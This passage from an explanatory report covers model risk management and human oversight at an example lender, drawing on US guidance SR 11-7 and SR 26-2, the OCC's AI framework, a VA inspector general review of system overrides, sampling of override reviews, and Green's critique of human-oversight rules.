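The lender already lets its expert reviewers read the model, settings, prompts and logs. They also need a test environment, a separate copy of the system where nothing they do affects a client. It should include old versions of the model and prompts, because a reviewer who investigates a January refusal in June has to rerun the version that produced it. If a supplier keeps its code secret, the reviewer can still run the lender's past loans through the product and compare its estimates with how those loans turned out.

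Reviewers stay independent by taking no part in deciding cases, and their authority depends on what they can suspend. The lender's reviewers may suspend the whole model, but doing so is expensive, so a reviewer with a moderate concern about restaurant applications will hesitate. Reviewers should therefore also be able to suspend the model for restaurants alone, while analysts decide those applications. Supervisors should have to answer each of the reviewers' findings in writing by a set date. If they don't, the finding goes to the board member who has no lending target.

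### US guidance from 2011 to 2026

SR 11-7, a guidance letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, set the pattern for model risk management in US banks. It called for banks to analyse overrides and treated frequent ones as a sign that a model might need revision. At the example lender, if advisors keep overriding the model's refusals of firms that closed for a few months, and those firms repay, the application form should include a question about closures.

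On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new letter keeps effective challenge and the comparison of a model's output with real outcomes, but MathWorks' *Under SR 26-2, Misclassification Is the New Model Risk* points out that it no longer spells out override analysis. Comparing estimates with outcomes can show that a model is wrong about restaurants, but the reasons staff give for overriding it may explain why.

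MathWorks advises banks to decide which old practices to keep and to record their reasons. The company sells modelling software to banks, so it has an interest in thorough controls, but the advice takes little effort to follow. A bank that stops analysing overrides without recording why may struggle to defend the decision if a later administration restores the old approach.

SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, but a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A former senior regulator cited by MathWorks notes that a 2018 statement and rules from 2021 had already denied such guidance the force of law. He thinks the rewrite was aimed mainly at examiners who had treated SR 11-7 as a set of requirements.

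The letter also has a narrow scope. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model leaves out software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The letter also excludes generative AI, such as language-model assistants, and agentic AI, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. At a large bank, SR 26-2 would cover a model like the example lender's default model but not an assistant like the one that drafts the lender's letters.

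When the regulators issued the letter, they promised to ask for public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The promise appears in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned.

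PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

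The OCC announced a framework on 4 November, in *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which it now calls super intelligence after an executive order. The framework is most relevant to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

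Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a person who oversees a running system should have the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

CRA says that countries' approaches to model risk are diverging. A bank that also operates in the UK, Canada or Singapore therefore cannot assume that controls designed around SR 26-2 will satisfy regulators there.

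### Overrides in US veterans' benefits

An inspection of the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows what can happen when nobody reviews overrides. Staff who decide veterans' disability claims use software that warns them of possible mistakes and calculates suggested results. The software follows fixed rules and makes no predictions, so a comparable tool at a bank could fall outside SR 26-2's definition of a model. Staff may override it if they justify doing so.

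The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (May 2026) examined overrides from April to September 2024. The inspectors could judge these overrides more easily than a lender can judge its own, because regulations usually determine whether an override was right, while a lender has to wait to see whether the loan defaults.

They sampled five kinds of override separately:

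| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Number sampled | Estimated share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against an unnecessary medical re-examination | 660 | 137 | 75% |
| Warning against counting the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 36% |
| Prompt to consider an extra payment for severe disability | 11,400 | 10 | None found |
| Calculated diagnosis code or severity | 12,600 | 24 | None found |
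| Suggested start date for benefits | 160 | 12 | None found |

The first two kinds account for about 26,600 overrides, of which an estimated 9,900, or 37%, were faulty. In about 5,200 of these, staff should not have overridden the warning. One employee, for example, overrode the warning about double counting and used the same foot pain to support payments for both flat feet and inflamed tissue in the feet, which cost the department about $3,700. In the other 4,700 faulty overrides, staff were right to override the warning but did not justify it adequately.

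The inspectors sampled about a fifth of the re-examination overrides but only one in 425 of those about double counting. This gave them enough of the rarer re-examination overrides to study, but it meant they could not estimate the overall fault rate just by adding up the faults. In the combined sample, 116 of 198 overrides (59%) were faulty. Weighting each one by the number of overrides it represented reduced the estimated fault rate to 37%.

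That estimate depends heavily on the 61 double-counting cases, so its 90% confidence interval runs from 27% to 47%. The findings of no faults are even less certain. If one in five overrides of the prompt about severe disability were faulty, a sample of ten would still contain no faulty ones about 11% of the time.

The inspectors found no faults in 24 cases involving calculated severity, which also conflicts with the agency's own evaluation in the 2025 financial year. That evaluation concentrated on the same kind of override and found only about 64% of the overrides it reviewed to be accurate. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, so the two teams probably used different standards or drew different cases.

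### Missing reviews and missing guidance

In January 2018, the agency made the quality teams in its offices responsible for reviewing overrides and giving feedback to the staff who made them. It removed the review procedures in February 2019 and the responsibility itself in July 2020. The lists of overrides were slow to sort, some entries were for overrides that staff had later reversed, and most overrides turned out to be correct.

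The high overall share of sound overrides was a poor reason for the agency to stop reviewing them. In 2024, about 81% of all overrides were sound, but three-quarters of those about re-examinations were not. The agency could have kept reviewing the re-examination overrides, about 110 a month nationwide, and checked only a small sample of the rest.

The inspectors blame the faults on the lack of regular reviews and of guidance on justifications. They have no error rate from 2018 measured in the same way, so they cannot say how many faults the reviews would have prevented. But some staff told the inspectors that, without feedback, they had assumed their overrides were correct.

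The agency had never published guidance on what a valid justification should contain. When the inspectors asked, officials replied that it should explain how the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis", which gives an employee little idea of what to write. All 31 staff members the inspectors asked agreed that guidance would help. Even when staff were right to override the warning about double counting, more than a fifth of their justifications were invalid. The example lender's override form avoids much of this problem by asking for a fact instead of a justification.

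The software had a page for reviewing overrides, but several quality team members had no access to it, and some office staff did not know it existed. One office reported more than 15,000 overrides awaiting review. A separate dashboard did not show whether anyone had reviewed an override, and it counted overrides that staff had reversed before the final decision.

The known cost was small. In the sample, 12 unwarranted overrides led to about $67,200 in avoidable payments, but the inspectors did not project that figure to all overrides. Other unwarranted overrides may cost money later, when a veteran attends an unnecessary examination or the agency recalculates a benefit. The agency accepted all five recommendations and planned to publish guidance on justifications by the end of July 2026 and to restore override reviews by the end of that year.

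### What the lender should log

The inspectors sampled only overrides, so they could not find cases in which staff had wrongly obeyed a warning. A lender that wants to find both kinds of mistake has to log every recommendation, including the ones staff accept. For each decision, the example lender records:

- the recommendation, estimate and reasons as they appeared on the user's screen, with the versions of the model and prompt
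- every figure before and after a correction, and the document that supports the change
- who decided, in which role and with what limit, and whether an AI agent acted for them
- when the person opened the file, which documents they read, and when they decided
- any override, with its reason, and whether it stood or someone reversed it before the final decision
- who reviewed the decision later and what they found
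- whether the client repaid, defaulted or received an extension

When an assistant drafts a letter, the log keeps both the draft and the version the advisor sent. Reading times need some caution, because a user can leave a document open without reading it, and an experienced analyst may have good reasons for reading quickly.

### Sampling accepted and overridden cases

The lender makes 3,000 decisions a quarter, of which 180 are overrides. If the reviewers read 90 overrides and 90 accepted recommendations, at half an hour each, the work takes each of them 15 hours a month. They look for figures that disagree with their sources, and for evidence in the file that should have changed the decision. Suppose they find the following:

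| | Decisions | Files read | Faulty | Estimated faults in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 180 | 90 | 18 | 36 |
| Accepted recommendations | 2,820 | 90 | 9 | 282 |
| Total | 3,000 | 180 | 27 | 318 |

Overrides are faulty twice as often as accepted recommendations, but almost nine-tenths of the faults are in cases where staff followed the model. A review of overrides alone would have missed them. The unweighted fault rate is 27 in 180, or 15%, while the weighted estimate for all decisions is 10.6%. Only nine faults were found among accepted recommendations, which is too few for a precise figure, and the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

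The reviewers should choose the files at random within each group, not let a supervisor pick them. They may read a larger share of a small, risky group, such as approvals above 30%, as long as they weight the results. They should also read the documents and write down their own view before they see the decision or learn whether the client repaid, because knowing about a default will make a reasonable approval look careless.

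### Figures to compare by role

A single figure for the whole firm would mix people who do different jobs, so the reviewers calculate separate figures for each role.

| Role | Figures to follow | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Overrides in each direction; defaults compared with the model's estimates | Many estimates just below 10% and few just above it, which may mean that advisors adjust figures before entering them |
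| Analyst | How far first estimates differ from the model's; how often a second analyst disagrees | First estimates that almost always match the model's |
| Operations staff | Share of test files with a known fault that staff pass; corrections without a source document | More faults passed on busy days |
| Supervisor | Share of reviews that change a decision; time per review; age of the oldest case | Long runs of approvals, or a growing queue |
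| Model risk reviewer | Days from a report to a first finding; faults that clients or clerks found first | Findings that nobody has answered |

The reviewers should also compare overrides across groups of applicants. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. At the lender, advisors might argue against refusals more often for clients who resemble them, even if the model treats everyone alike.

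### Rubber-stamping, overload and stale rights

Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since users should accept good recommendations. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Staff given a target for disagreement could meet it with pointless overrides.

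The reviewers can learn more from cases where they know how often a careful reader should disagree. In the lender's trial of second looks, supervisors corrected at least 12% of difficult cases within two percentage points of the cut-off. If that rate still holds, a supervisor who reads such cases properly will approve 30 in a row about 2% of the time. After a run that long, the reviewers have reason to check whether the supervisor opened the accounts, and to slip in a test file with a known fault. A signature alone proves little, since supervisors also approved the probation overrides that made risk rankings less accurate.

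An overloaded supervisor can produce the same pattern without being careless. If reviews get shorter and corrections rarer only when the queue is long, overload is the likely cause, and the lender should send fewer cases for review or find more reviewers, as it does when supervisors' hours run out. More time is unlikely to help a supervisor who approves everything even in a quiet week.

To find stale rights, the reviewers list each quarter the permissions unused for 90 days, temporary roles past their end date, and individual limits overdue for review. An unused right may still be necessary; for example, a year may pass without anyone having to suspend the model. The reviewers should also check for missing rights by having each person open the tools their job requires. At the veterans' agency, this test would have identified the quality staff who could not open the page for reviewing overrides.

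Someone must check the reviewers too. Under SR 26-2, internal auditors generally judge whether the reviewers' work is rigorous and effective, rather than repeating their tests. The example lender, with 28 people, is unlikely to have an audit department, so its board member could hire an outside auditor for a few days a year. The auditor might repeat five reviews from the original files and trace ten past findings to see whether anything changed.

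### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that rules requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions that involve no person, some require that people keep discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

He identifies two flaws. First, people are generally poor at overseeing AI. They accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. Second, as a result, a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for mistakes from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

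Green's main example of shifted blame is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief and the companies behind the software both blamed the police investigation, although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system.

A lender could do something similar if its model learned to refuse applicants from certain postcodes. Managers might point out that advisors can override any refusal. Overrides would help the few applicants whose advisors objected, but everyone else from those postcodes would still be refused. If a loan approved by override defaulted, the advisor would answer for it.

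The strongest evidence against Green's first point comes from settings where staff had information that the algorithm lacked. He acknowledges that child welfare hotline workers caught many of the algorithm's errors. The suppliers who improved on a model's credit limits are another example. But most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than their risk tool, which supports Green's view that discretion often does harm. Oversight has to be tested for each group of users and each kind of decision.

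Green accepts that better design might help. One promising method is to have people record their own decision before seeing the algorithm's, as the example lender does with some of its analysts' cases. When he wrote, he thought written justifications and supervisors' approval of overrides still needed evaluation. The probation and veterans' findings suggest neither is enough alone.

His second point is that even perfect reviewers could not justify a system that should not exist, and their success would make it harder to argue for removing it. He also argues that if officials distrust an algorithm so much that they want people to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it instead of relying on overrides to compensate for its flaws. SR 11-7 drew a similar conclusion from frequent overrides.

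Green proposes institutional oversight rather than removing people and letting algorithms decide everything. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval, and would have to keep monitoring how people use it.

A private lender can follow most of this. Before launch, its reviewers could test whether analysts using the model make better decisions than the model alone, and the board could refuse to count human review as a safeguard unless the analysts do. The lender should also record who approved the model and its cut-off, so that an advisor is not the only person answerable when a loan goes wrong. Public approval is harder to reproduce, because the lender's board has a financial interest in the model and loan applicants have no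 vote.
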